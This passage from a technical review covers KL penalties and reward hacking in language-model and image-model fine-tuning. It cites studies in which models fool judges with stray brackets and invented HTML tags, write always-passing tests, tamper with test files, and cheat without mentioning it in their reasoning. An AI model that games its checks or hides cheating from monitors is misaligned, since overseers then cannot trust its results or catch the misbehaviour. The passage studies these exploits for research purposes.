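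The team first tried a constant penalty per token. When the agent found a strategy with high reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget over the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward.

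The agents learned to send empty teacher messages, which tended to produce empty student replies that the classifier scored as neutral, worth 0.5. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it could not reliably keep the student silent, but it still used almost its whole budget trying. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few messages, because once both speakers had been silent for a while, the base model predicted more silence.

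GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against base model | base model, 88.7% | base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against base model | base model, 84.7% | base model, 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

A KL budget of 10 nats allows an agent to always do something that the base model does in one of every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence, though they did not measure the rate in the training data. If they are right, the agent was further from the people who wrote the data than from the base model that imitated them.

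The team also retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty messages were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The paper therefore recommends tracking the total divergence instead of the average per token.

The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show, with little KL divergence from the base model. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test whether near-optimal policies are simple in general. The result also does not require anything like Solomonoff induction, since language models tend to continue any repeated pattern.

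Readers of the LessWrong post by Cohen and colleagues disagreed about how general the problem is. One argued that where past rewards are a reliable guide to future rewards, past behaviour should also be a reliable guide to normal behaviour. Another replied that rewards extend further, because a person can sensibly reward an agent for curing malaria even if the agent takes steps the person would not have taken. A third compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to fool a classifier. This reader suggested penalising abnormality in summaries of a text as well as in its tokens, but nobody in the discussion tested the idea.

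### Imitators that ask for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all the models it considers. The pessimistic imitator keeps only the models that remain plausible and assigns each action the lowest probability found among them. These minimums usually sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

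In the coin example, suppose two models remain plausible, one in which heads never occurs and one in which it has a probability of 1%. The pessimistic imitator assigns a probability of 0 to heads and 99% to tails, and asks for help the remaining 1% of the time. Any policy that can produce heads then has an infinite KL divergence from the imitator.

If the true model of the trusted people is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so any upper bound on the first also bounds the second. The probability of asking for help becomes small over time, since the sum of its cube over all steps is finite.

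Cohen and colleagues could not test the method because it is intractable. An ensemble of networks might approximate the set of plausible models, but they hesitate to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic, because it might leave out the model that matters. The developer must also decide how implausible a model has to be before the imitator drops it. A cautious threshold keeps more models and causes more requests for help. An agent that avoids everything people might never do will also miss some of the best strategies.

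*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), a follow-up, changes the agent's beliefs about reward instead of using a KL penalty. The agent always receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward of −L is possible. After long experience of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a great deal to lose. A trusted mentor takes over when the agent's expected future reward falls to −1 or below. For example, if L is 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −L forever is enough for the mentor to take over.

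The proof relies on the Solomonoff predictor's open-mindedness, which is also what defeats the KL penalty. The predictor can't rule out that a simple, unprecedented event will lead to disaster, so the agent hands over control to a mentor when one occurs. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent will never be the first to trigger an event whose shortest description has K bits, provided that L is at least 2^(K+C) for some constant C, so each extra bit doubles the L required. The agent also learns to do about as well as its best mentor while consulting mentors less and less often. But it too is impossible to compute, it doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad, and it might build a successor without the safeguard.

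### Base models that are too confident

A base model can also make useful behaviour too unlikely. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots that learn from rewards under a KL penalty toward a base policy, which itself imitates expert demonstrations. In each situation, the base policy is a normal distribution over actions with mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀. If the fine-tuned policy has mean m and standard deviation s, the divergence is

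log(s₀/s) + [s² + (m − m₀)²] / (2s₀²) − ½

As s₀ approaches zero, the divergence goes to infinity. If both policies have the same variance and their means differ by 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 5 nats at a variance of 0.001. The penalty's gradient also grows in proportion to 1/s₀², which makes training unstable.

Rudner and colleagues found that the neural network base policies they trained by the usual method were most certain far from the demonstrations, where they should have been least certain. The policies' variance was small near the demonstrations and almost zero elsewhere, so the penalty was strongest where the base policy had the least data to support it. In one experiment, they fixed the base policy's mean and lowered only its variance, which made the penalty and the gradients grow enormously and performance stall or collapse.

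Setting a minimum variance prevents the infinity but still pulls the robot toward bad guesses. The team instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. They tested both approaches on a task where a robot hand opens a door, using the same means for all base policies. The robot succeeded nearly 100% of the time with the Gaussian process's variances, but at most 20% of the time with those of neural networks, including ensembles, even with a minimum variance of about 0.01. Training with the Gaussian process took longer, in one case nearly four times as long per round.

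A language model rarely gives any text a probability of exactly zero, but the KL penalty can still be prohibitive. A correct solution with a base probability of one in a billion incurs a penalty of 20.7 nats. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) relaxes the penalty on "critical tokens", where the model must make choices outside its pre-training data. This encouraged exploration at those tokens, though the only test was on simple arithmetic with GPT-2, a small, old model.

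These remedies give the optimiser more freedom where the base model is uncertain, whereas Cohen and colleagues want it to stop there and ask. That freedom is fairly safe when the reward is trustworthy, as when a sensor confirms that the door is open, but it lets the optimiser exploit the errors in a flawed proxy.

### Moving the reference during training

The base model can be replaced as the reference during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term can come to dominate the loss in long runs, so that the model almost stops changing. It solves this by periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained, a step called a reference reset.

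Each stage then tilts the result of the previous one. If every stage reaches its optimum, the model after i stages is

pᵢ(x) ∝ p0(x) exp(i r(x)/β)

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that this is the same tilted distribution a fixed reference would give with penalty strength β/i. Enough resets can therefore undo any penalty. The table shows the three-output example at β = 3, where a single stage is harmless.

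| Stage | Exploit | True reward | KL from the stage's reference (nats) | KL from the original base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 11% | −0.36 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 38% | −1.7 | 0.25 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 74% | −3.6 | 0.28 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 93% | −4.6 | 0.12 | 6.2 |

No stage moves more than 0.28 nats from its own reference, and the six divergences add up to less than 0.8. But the final model is 6.2 nats from the original, which is possible because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. A reset also weakens the penalty on any exploit the model has already picked up, because the new reference gives that exploit a higher probability. Making the exploit certain requires a divergence of 6.9 nats from the original base model but only 2.2 from the stage-3 model.

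If a developer resets the reference model, the earlier bounds on reward errors still hold for the divergence from the original base model. The developer can keep measuring that divergence, but the penalty no longer limits it.

Resetting the reference makes sense if the reward is reliable. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem where the base model gives the best response at least one time in six, yet training with a fixed reference takes exponentially long to get close to the maximum reward. Even with exact gradients, the average reward rises at first while the probability of the best response falls almost to zero, and training then barely progresses. A KL penalty weak enough to allow near-maximal reward is too weak to prevent this fall.

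With resets, each stage can use a strong penalty, which keeps the model close to its reference and makes optimisation easy. If every stage reaches its optimum, the gap to the maximum reward after i stages is at most (β/i) log C, where C is the inverse of the base model's probability of giving a best response, averaged over prompts. Huang and colleagues extend this to approximate optimisation and prove that simplified versions of common algorithms need only a moderate number of steps and samples. Those proofs assume that training adjusts only a final layer over fixed features.

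These theorems define the best response as the one with the highest reward in training. If that reward is a flawed proxy, the best response may be the exploit, and the theorems then guarantee that training finds it efficiently. The guarantee depends on C only through its logarithm, so the exploit can be rare in the base model.

Resets have worked better in experiments than the formula for pᵢ suggests. *Gradient Regularization* used a large reward model as the true reward and trained smaller models to summarise Reddit posts. The table gives each model's win rate (%) against the reference summaries.

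| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5 | 82.0 |

For Pythia 1B, no fixed β did as well as resets, although both approaches have the same possible targets. The benefit must therefore come from the path training takes. The paper's explanation is that long stages let the model settle where small changes in its parameters hardly affect the reward, and that the proxy is more accurate there. But on a second dataset of general instructions, resets were slightly better than a fixed penalty for one model size and worse for two.

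Developers can also collect new comparisons from the current model and use them to update the reward model. If they do this at each reset, the region where the reward model is accurate moves with the reference, but they have to pay for new labels every time.

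## What the penalty did in language-model training runs

A developer can't work out from theory alone how far a policy can diverge from the base model before a real reward model's errors dominate. Finding out takes many training runs and a measurement of true reward in each, which is expensive when people supply it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human labellers. Most later experiments copy this design.

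### The gold-model experiments

The "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, and its score defined the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and measured how the gold score varied with KL divergence from the base model. Only one set of runs used a KL penalty.

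The gold score rose at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of KL(p‖p0), the team fitted the gain in gold score with two formulas:

best-of-n: d (A − B d)

reinforcement learning: d (A − B log d)

A and B are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. By these formulas, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = A/(2B) and falls back to the base model's level at four times the peak's KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at log d = A/B − 1 and falls back to the base model's level at e², or about 7.4, times the peak's KL divergence. The team chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, then used it to predict the results at n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

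In the reinforcement-learning runs, a larger reward model had a smaller B and nearly the same A, so the peak came after more optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the language model mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter model peaked at almost the same divergence as the 1.2-billion-parameter one.

One riddle from the best-of-n runs, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", gives an idea of what the proxy rewarded. The answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a rambling sentence about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34.

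The gold score would never have fallen if the proxy's errors had been normally distributed noise, independent of a normally distributed true reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi analysed this benign case. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, which is the problem the KL penalty is supposed to prevent.

To test the penalty, the 1.2-billion-parameter model was trained with several values of β. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, as expected, because the optimum of the penalised objective has the highest proxy reward available at its divergence. It made no measurable difference to the gold score at that divergence, so the additional proxy reward was all error.

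The penalty did change how far the model moved. Without it, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while a strong enough penalty made it level off. Gao and colleagues conclude that the penalty affected the gold score much as stopping the run early would. The penalty is still of some use, since a penalised run can settle at a chosen divergence instead of passing through it, but choosing the right divergence requires knowing where the gold score peaks.

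They warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings. The training algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves from a recent copy of the model, which indirectly slows the drift from the base model. The experiment therefore compared runs that had both this restraint and the explicit penalty with runs that had only this restraint. The indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

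Collecting new labels should help more than the penalty, because it changes the curve of gold score against distance. Suppose a developer divides the same total distance d equally among k successive reward models, each trained on fresh comparisons. If A and B stay the same and distances add up, the formula for reinforcement learning gains a term B d log k, so the peak gold score is k times as high and occurs at k² times the divergence. The team did not test this prediction and expects it to fail for large k.

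A gold model is a proxy for what people want. It belongs to the same family of models as the reward models trained on its labels, so they may well make some of the same mistakes. An answer that exploits a shared mistake raises both scores and so looks like an improvement in the experiment. The curves are good evidence that overoptimisation happens, but a poor guide to how many nats of KL divergence are safe with human judges.

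### The same pattern in direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested whether DPO-trained models still get worse with more optimisation. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, at seven values of β, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

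Win rates again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The formula Gao's team fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, and about the same as that of a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence. With the weakest constraint, the model was at its best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model moved furthest from its base and began to deteriorate almost immediately.

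The team also tried two other losses. SLiC behaved much like DPO. IPO uses (z − 1)², where z is β times the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected outputs. Unlike DPO's loss, this loss rises again once z exceeds 1. IPO models stayed closer to the base model at the same β and were less prone to overoptimisation, with little or none in the largest. χPO, whose penalty grows faster with the density ratio, was likewise less sensitive to a small β.

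A developer would have had trouble finding the peak from the training statistics. Rafailov and colleagues found little relation between a model's win rate and either its loss or how accurately its implied rewards ranked the comparisons. Correcting for length, which DPO tends to exploit, changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not remove the decline.

### Which recipes kept the penalty

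The penalty became less common when developers turned to tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. GRPO originally included it, but DAPO, a later variant, leaves it out by default. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the published training recipes for the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 also dropped it, while Kimi K2's kept it.

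Developers who drop the penalty want the model to move further from its base than the penalty allows. They also avoid running a second model, and they can point to the finding by Gao's team that the penalty need not improve true reward. Developers who keep it say it stabilises training. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert says that the best practices for regularisation in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks differ from those for learned reward models.

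Dropping the penalty is easier to justify if the checker is hard to fool. But an automatic checker can accept wrong answers, and a coding task may let the model tamper with the tests. Several recent experiments compare runs with and without the penalty where the checker can be exploited in these ways.

### Correct answers, formatting and a weak judge

*Gradient Regularization* compares training with no regularisation, with a KL penalty at β = 0.05, and with the paper's own method. The comparison uses two Qwen2.5 models and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A rule checked the answers in half of the runs, and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model scored them in the other half after seeing the correct solution. The table gives accuracy on test problems in per cent.

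| Model and grader | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, rule | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| 1.5B, rule | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| 0.5B, judge | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| 1.5B, judge | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The penalty helped most in the last row, where the larger model lost its ability to solve the problems when trained against the judge without it. Models trained without the penalty learned to fool the judge with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. The tilted distribution gives such exploits little probability even at a small β if honest correct answers earn the same score, because the base model rarely writes strings of brackets.

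With the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and did not improve the larger model's. A correct answer earned a reward of 2, so at β = 0.05 the target distribution multiplies the base model's odds of a correct answer by e⁴⁰. A model that matched this target would solve almost any problem that its base could solve even once in a billion attempts. The penalised model solved fewer than half, so it must have been far from the target, and the drop in accuracy came from slower or less effective training rather than from the target itself. The team computed the penalty in the loss, where common estimators do not have the intended gradient.

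Gradient regularisation penalises the squared length of the reward's gradient, without using a reference model. This steers training toward parameters where small changes hardly affect the reward. The reasoning is that similar answers should have similar true rewards, so a proxy that differs sharply between them must be wrong about at least one. The program computes the gradient, takes a tiny step along it, computes it again, and uses the difference between the two gradients. This raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

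The proof supporting gradient regularisation assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, an assumption that does not hold for text. Gradient regularisation would also fail on a proxy that overrates a broad range of similar answers. The comparison with KL may slightly favour gradient regularisation, since the team tried two learning rates for it on these tasks but only one value of β.

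For general instructions, the researchers did tune each method separately. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the finished models. The win rates against reference answers, in per cent, were as follows.

| Model | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
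| Qwen2.5 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |

All of these runs used early stopping, so here the penalty achieved something that early stopping alone did not. This differs from what Gao's team found. The two experiments used different algorithms, models and reward models, and neither isolates the reason their results differ. Whether the penalty is equivalent to early stopping evidently depends on the setting.

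### Too weak or too strong

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found similar reward hacking at every KL coefficient it tested (β = 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1). It trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge based on Qwen3-14B that gave scores without reasoning first, and used the much larger gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. Even β = 0.1 allows the policy to tilt very steeply toward high-reward outputs, so these penalties may have been too weak.

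*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports the opposite problem on coding tasks. The exploit was to define a test function that always passes and submit it with an incorrect solution. Without regularisation, 49.8% of responses did this under the training system prompt. A KL penalty reduced the rate to zero under every system prompt tested, but accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's. The penalty prevented the exploit largely by preventing the model from learning. PPR, an alternative regulariser from the same paper, suppressed the exploit and kept the gain in accuracy. Cohen and colleagues had faced the same dilemma with Mixtral.

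A penalty can even preserve exploits that training would otherwise remove. *Wrong the Same Way* shows this with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters that multiplies single digits, which is small enough to compute the probability of every answer exactly. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct product and one specific wrong answer. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the accepted ones.

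When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training without a penalty reduced the share of those answers to about 2.5%. The model uses the same parameters for all problems, so training on each problem where a given wrong answer was rejected also made that answer less likely on the problem where it was accepted. Raising β to 0.3 brought the share back to the base model's level, as the formula for p* implies, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. At that β, the tilt multiplies the odds of an accepted answer by only 28. If the base model gives an accepted answer 2% of the time, p* does so 36% of the time.

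A penalty that holds the model to the base model's mix of honest and dishonest answers would help, however, when all problems accept the same wrong answer. Few or no problems then train the model away from that answer, and unpenalised GRPO raised the exploits' share by 66 percentage points. Whether to use a penalty therefore depends on whether training without one would improve or worsen the mix, which a developer usually can't predict.

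### Measures aimed at the exploit

A developer who knows what the exploit looks like has more direct remedies than a KL penalty. In *Countdown-Code*, a model could cheat only by tampering with a file, which a simple file comparison detects. The team tried subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever this happened, and removing cheating examples from the data used before reinforcement learning. They also tried inoculation prompting, which presents the exploit to the model as acceptable during training.

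Every measure kept the exploitation rate below 20%, but only the first two preserved performance on the task. With the examples filtered out, exploitation stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward reached about 0.78. Increasing the fixed deduction also reduced exploitation on other coding tasks. The exploitation rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 38% to 15% on one set of problems and from 14% to 3% on another.

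Repairing the checker is another option, but the result depends on which errors the repair removes. *Wrong the Same Way* compared two repairs that removed equally many wrongly accepted answers. Removing the one wrong answer that every problem accepted led to 98.7% accuracy, while removing the wrong answers specific to each problem led to 90.9%. The gap widened to 38 points with a higher learning rate.

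These remedies require someone to have already found the exploit, whereas the KL penalty is meant to work on unanticipated exploits. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* proposes a penalty that keeps this advantage without penalising changes in the model's answers. It measures the KL divergence between the trained and base models' next-token predictions on the prompt only. On three tasks where ordinary training led to exploitation rates of up to 100%, the penalty kept the rate below 3%, with accuracy as good or better.

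The theory of the tilted distribution does not explain this result, because a penalty on the prompt does not penalise any response. A model with separate parameters for reading and writing could exploit the reward without incurring the penalty, so the method must work through parameters that reading and writing share. Experiments that altered the model's internal activity support this, since changes made while it read the prompt controlled exploitation better than changes made while it wrote the response.

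### Hidden reasoning and broader misbehaviour

A model that learns to cheat on its training tasks can begin to misbehave elsewhere, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a clear rise in misalignment when models started to exploit their reward, and no rise in runs where the models never learned to. A KL penalty that prevents the exploit should therefore prevent the misalignment too. It is less clear whether the penalty helps if a model learns the exploit anyway.

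In *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute trained Olmo-3-32b on coding problems that it solved less than 2% of the time. The prompt described three ways to cheat the tests and asked the model not to use them. The model learned to cheat both without a KL penalty and with one at β = 0.02.

This is unsurprising given the formula for p*. A successful cheat earned 4 points, enough at that β to outweigh a divergence of 200 nats, so the penalty could hardly stop the model from passing the tests by any available means.

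The penalty did affect the model's written reasoning: in all three pairs of runs, the penalised model more often cheated without mentioning it there. In Qwen-2.5-32b, such unfaithful reasoning was already common without a penalty and became nearly universal with one. The team's explanation is that the model can carry out these simple cheats without planning them in writing, so writing about them adds no reward and the penalty pulls the reasoning back toward the base model's style.

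An open cheat and a silent one earn the same reward, so the tilted distribution p* keeps the base model's odds between them. If the base model is more likely to cheat silently than to announce that it will disobey its instructions, a penalised model will tend to do the same. Applying the penalty only to the final code roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. Keeping the full penalty but deducting half a point for unfaithful reasoning made the reasoning faithful.

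Golechha and colleagues then tested for broader misalignment. The model with only the KL penalty showed less of it than the unpenalised model, but the model with both the penalty and the deduction for unfaithful reasoning showed significantly more than the model with only the penalty. Misalignment therefore seems to be linked more to whether the model reasoned openly about cheating than to whether it had a KL penalty. If so, the penalty's apparent benefit came with the loss of reasoning that a human or automatic monitor could use to catch the cheating.

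### Setting β with true labels

In most comparisons, researchers choose β using the true reward, or the gold model that replaces it. Laidlaw and colleagues did so in their tests of occupancy penalties, and the tuned runs in *Gradient Regularization* used the same judge that had labelled the data. These results show how well a penalty can work at its best setting.

Wang and colleagues make the use of true labels an explicit part of their method. They leave the model unchanged and adjust how they select among its outputs, aiming at the distribution

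p(x) ∝ p0(x)^m exp(r(x)/β)

The exponent m acts as an inverse temperature for the base model. The usual tilted distribution has m = 1. A larger m concentrates the distribution on the outputs that are most likely under the base model, and m = 0 removes the base model's probabilities from the formula. The team sets m and β separately, using a small set of questions with known answers.

They tested this on multiple-choice science questions with images, using the 7-billion-parameter model LLaVA-1.5 and an artificial proxy that was right a chosen fraction of the time. Each question had at most five possible answers, so they could sample from the target exactly. The experiment therefore tests whether the target is a good one, separately from whether training would reach it. They calibrated m and β on 200 questions and tested them on 4,041 others.

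The model alone answered 63.4% of the questions correctly, or 66.1% when it always gave its most likely answer. Combining it with the proxy generally did at least as well as the better of the two. The best m was close to zero for an accurate proxy and larger for a mediocre one. When the proxy was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, the best setting reversed the sign of the tilt and used the proxy to identify wrong answers. With m fixed at 1 and the sign also fixed, calibration removed the tilt, leaving the base model.

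The small m for accurate proxies would be dangerous with free text. At m = 0, the target is the optimum for reward plus an entropy bonus, and Ziegler's team got varied gibberish from that combination. A small m is safe here because every possible output is a single letter.

A second test, on GSM8K, used four small language models to score up to 200 candidate answers from one of them. The team calibrated one weight for each model on 200 questions. With these weights, accuracy for answers from Gemma-3-1B rose from 43.7% to 60.1%, compared with 59.4% for the best version of best-of-n and 55.5% with equal weights. It rose further, to 62.8%, when the team always chose the highest-scoring candidate. For Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four, no method added more than about 3 points to its original 81.5%. When Qwen2-1.5B generated the answers, the best weight on its own likelihood was negative,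 so greater confidence from the base model lowered an answer's calibrated score.

When a question has only five possible answers, labelling it exposes every mistake the proxy makes on that question. In free text, 200 labelled samples could easily miss a rare exploit, and the calibrated β would then be too small.

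## What the penalty did in image-generator training runs

Reward exploitation by an image generator is often visible at a glance. A model rewarded only for attractive pictures may stop following the prompt, and one rewarded only for legible text may draw clean lettering on a blurred or blank background. In other cases each image looks fine, but the model draws nearly the same one every time. Passaro and colleagues point out that a score computed on one image at a time can't detect this.

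Most of the recent experiments start from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open flow model, and train it to score well on one of two automatic checks. GenEval runs an object detector to see whether an image contains the right objects in the right number, colour and position. The OCR task reads the text in the image and deducts a share of the score for each wrong character. Both checks measure these things fairly reliably, and the proxy's error comes from what they leave out. Researchers therefore also score the images with models they did not train against, such as ClipScore and the preference models PickScore, ImageReward and HPS.

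### A reward that ignores the prompt

*PRDP* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration by comparing its method, also called PRDP, with DDPO, a reinforcement-learning method that has no KL penalty. Like DPO, PRDP compares two outputs for the same prompt so that log Z cancels. It trains the model to make the difference between the two sampling paths' log-ratios equal the difference between their rewards, divided by β. The underlying penalty is the path KL, so the target is p* only if the sampler's output doesn't depend on its starting noise. This is roughly true of the 50-step DDPM sampler the team used.

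*PRDP: Proximal Reward Difference Prediction for Large-Scale Reward Finetuning of Diffusion Models* reports fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the LAION aesthetic score, which depends only on the image and not on the prompt. The prompts were the names of 45 common animals, and training lasted 250 rounds with 512 scored images in each. DDPO ended up drawing similar pictures whatever the animal. PRDP, with a KL penalty weight of β = 10, also raised the aesthetic score well above the base model's, but still drew the right animals. HPSv2 and PickScore, which were not used in training, supported this.

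The two methods differ in more than the penalty, so PRDP's own results at different β are better evidence. At β = 0.1, PRDP ignored the prompts as DDPO did, and reached an even higher aesthetic score. The outcome therefore depended on the penalty's strength. The published code averages the log-ratio over the 50 steps instead of summing it, so β = 10 corresponds to a penalty of at most 0.2 per nat of path KL. One extra point of aesthetic score then multiplies an image's odds by at least e⁵, or about 150, compared with at least e⁵⁰⁰ at β = 0.1.

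In their main experiments, Deng and colleagues trained on HPSv2 and PickScore with β no higher than 0.00003. At that setting, a difference of 0.01 in HPSv2 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring image by at least e³³³, so the target distribution almost ignores the base model. The images still looked good, presumably because each update was limited in size and training ran for a finite time. The experiments also measured success with the same reward used for training.

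### Penalising only suspicious images

A uniform penalty applies to every image that becomes more likely, including images that deserve their high scores. *GARDO* argues that this slows learning for no benefit, since only images that the proxy overrates need a penalty. A uniform penalty also keeps good images rare if the base model rarely produces them.

In the paper's counting experiment, the KL penalty reduced the gains from training. Models were trained to draw between one and nine objects, then tested on ten. The base model succeeded 1% of the time. After training with GRPO, the success rate was 28% without a penalty, 27% at β = 0.01 and 9% at β = 0.04. The paper's proposed method reached 38%.

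That method decides which images to penalise by comparing the proxy with two other reward models, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic score. For each image, it calculates

suspicion = (share of the batch that the image beats on the proxy) − (average share that it beats on the other two models)

At the start of training, the KL penalty applies only to the most suspicious 10% of images, and the program adjusts this percentage as training goes on. The method replaces the reference model with the current model at least every 100 steps. To favour variety, it multiplies the training signal of each better-than-average image by that image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group.

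The three-output example shows why a selective penalty could help. If the penalty applies only to the exploit, with β = 3 and a fixed reference, the optimum gives the good answer 99.9% of the time and the exploit 0.1%, for a true reward of 0.99. With a uniform penalty, the true reward never exceeds 0.108 at any β. But if the check misses the exploit, the exploit goes unpenalised and the model produces it every time. The check will miss any exploit that also scores well on the two other models. The objective also doesn't keep the unpenalised outputs varied, so the method needs its separate bonus for variety.

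The table gives results after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval. Diversity is the average distance between images for the same prompt, measured on features from the vision model DINOv3.

| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | ClipScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 28.5 | 15.9 |
| GRPO, uniform penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 28.7 | 21.7 |
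| Selective penalty, no variety bonus | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 28.6 | 20.0 |
| Selective penalty with variety bonus | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 29.4 | 25.0 |

The selective penalty avoided most of the damage that unpenalised training did, with no loss of proxy reward, but PickScore and HPSv3 still ended below the base model's. The uniform penalty gave better results on both, but a much lower GenEval score. Because the comparison holds the number of steps fixed and not the proxy reward, it doesn't show which penalty gives better images at a given GenEval score. The diversity result is also less impressive than it looks, because the variety bonus uses the same DINOv3 features as the measurement.

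With a different training algorithm, DiffusionNFT, the selective method did better than a uniform penalty on the proxy and on most other scores after 400 steps. Training the uniformly penalised model for 1,200 steps instead of 400 raised its GenEval score from 0.72 to 0.90, but lowered HPSv3 from 11.5 to 10.0, so some of the penalty's apparent protection at 400 steps came from slower training.

Without a KL penalty, adding the two other reward models to the training reward, with a weight of 0.1 each, made the model learn the OCR task much more slowly than it did with the selective method.

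### Anchoring to the guided model

Image generators usually need classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's effect on each sampling step, to produce good pictures. Guidance doubles the number of network evaluations, so many fast fine-tuning methods omit it during training. If the penalty then compares the model with the base model's unguided predictions, it pulls the model toward unguided pictures, which users don't normally see because developers deploy the base model with guidance.

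In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the anchor, the fixed model toward which the penalty pulls. Their penalty is the squared difference between the trained model's unguided velocity and the base model's velocity with guidance. Without a reward, this penalty would teach the model to imitate guidance in a single network evaluation. The team also multiplied the penalty by each image's raw reward, which lies between 0 and 1. The model can therefore change freely on low-scoring images but stays closer to the anchor on high-scoring ones, where exploitation is more likely.

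Their main loss resembles PRDP's, but compares each image with the average of a group for the same prompt. It estimates log-ratios from how well each model removes noise from the finished image, and measures them against a slowly moving copy of the model. They use the fixed anchor because a moving reference compounds the tilt, as the formula for reference resets implies. When the team let the copy move faster, the model learned more quickly, but its images collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds.

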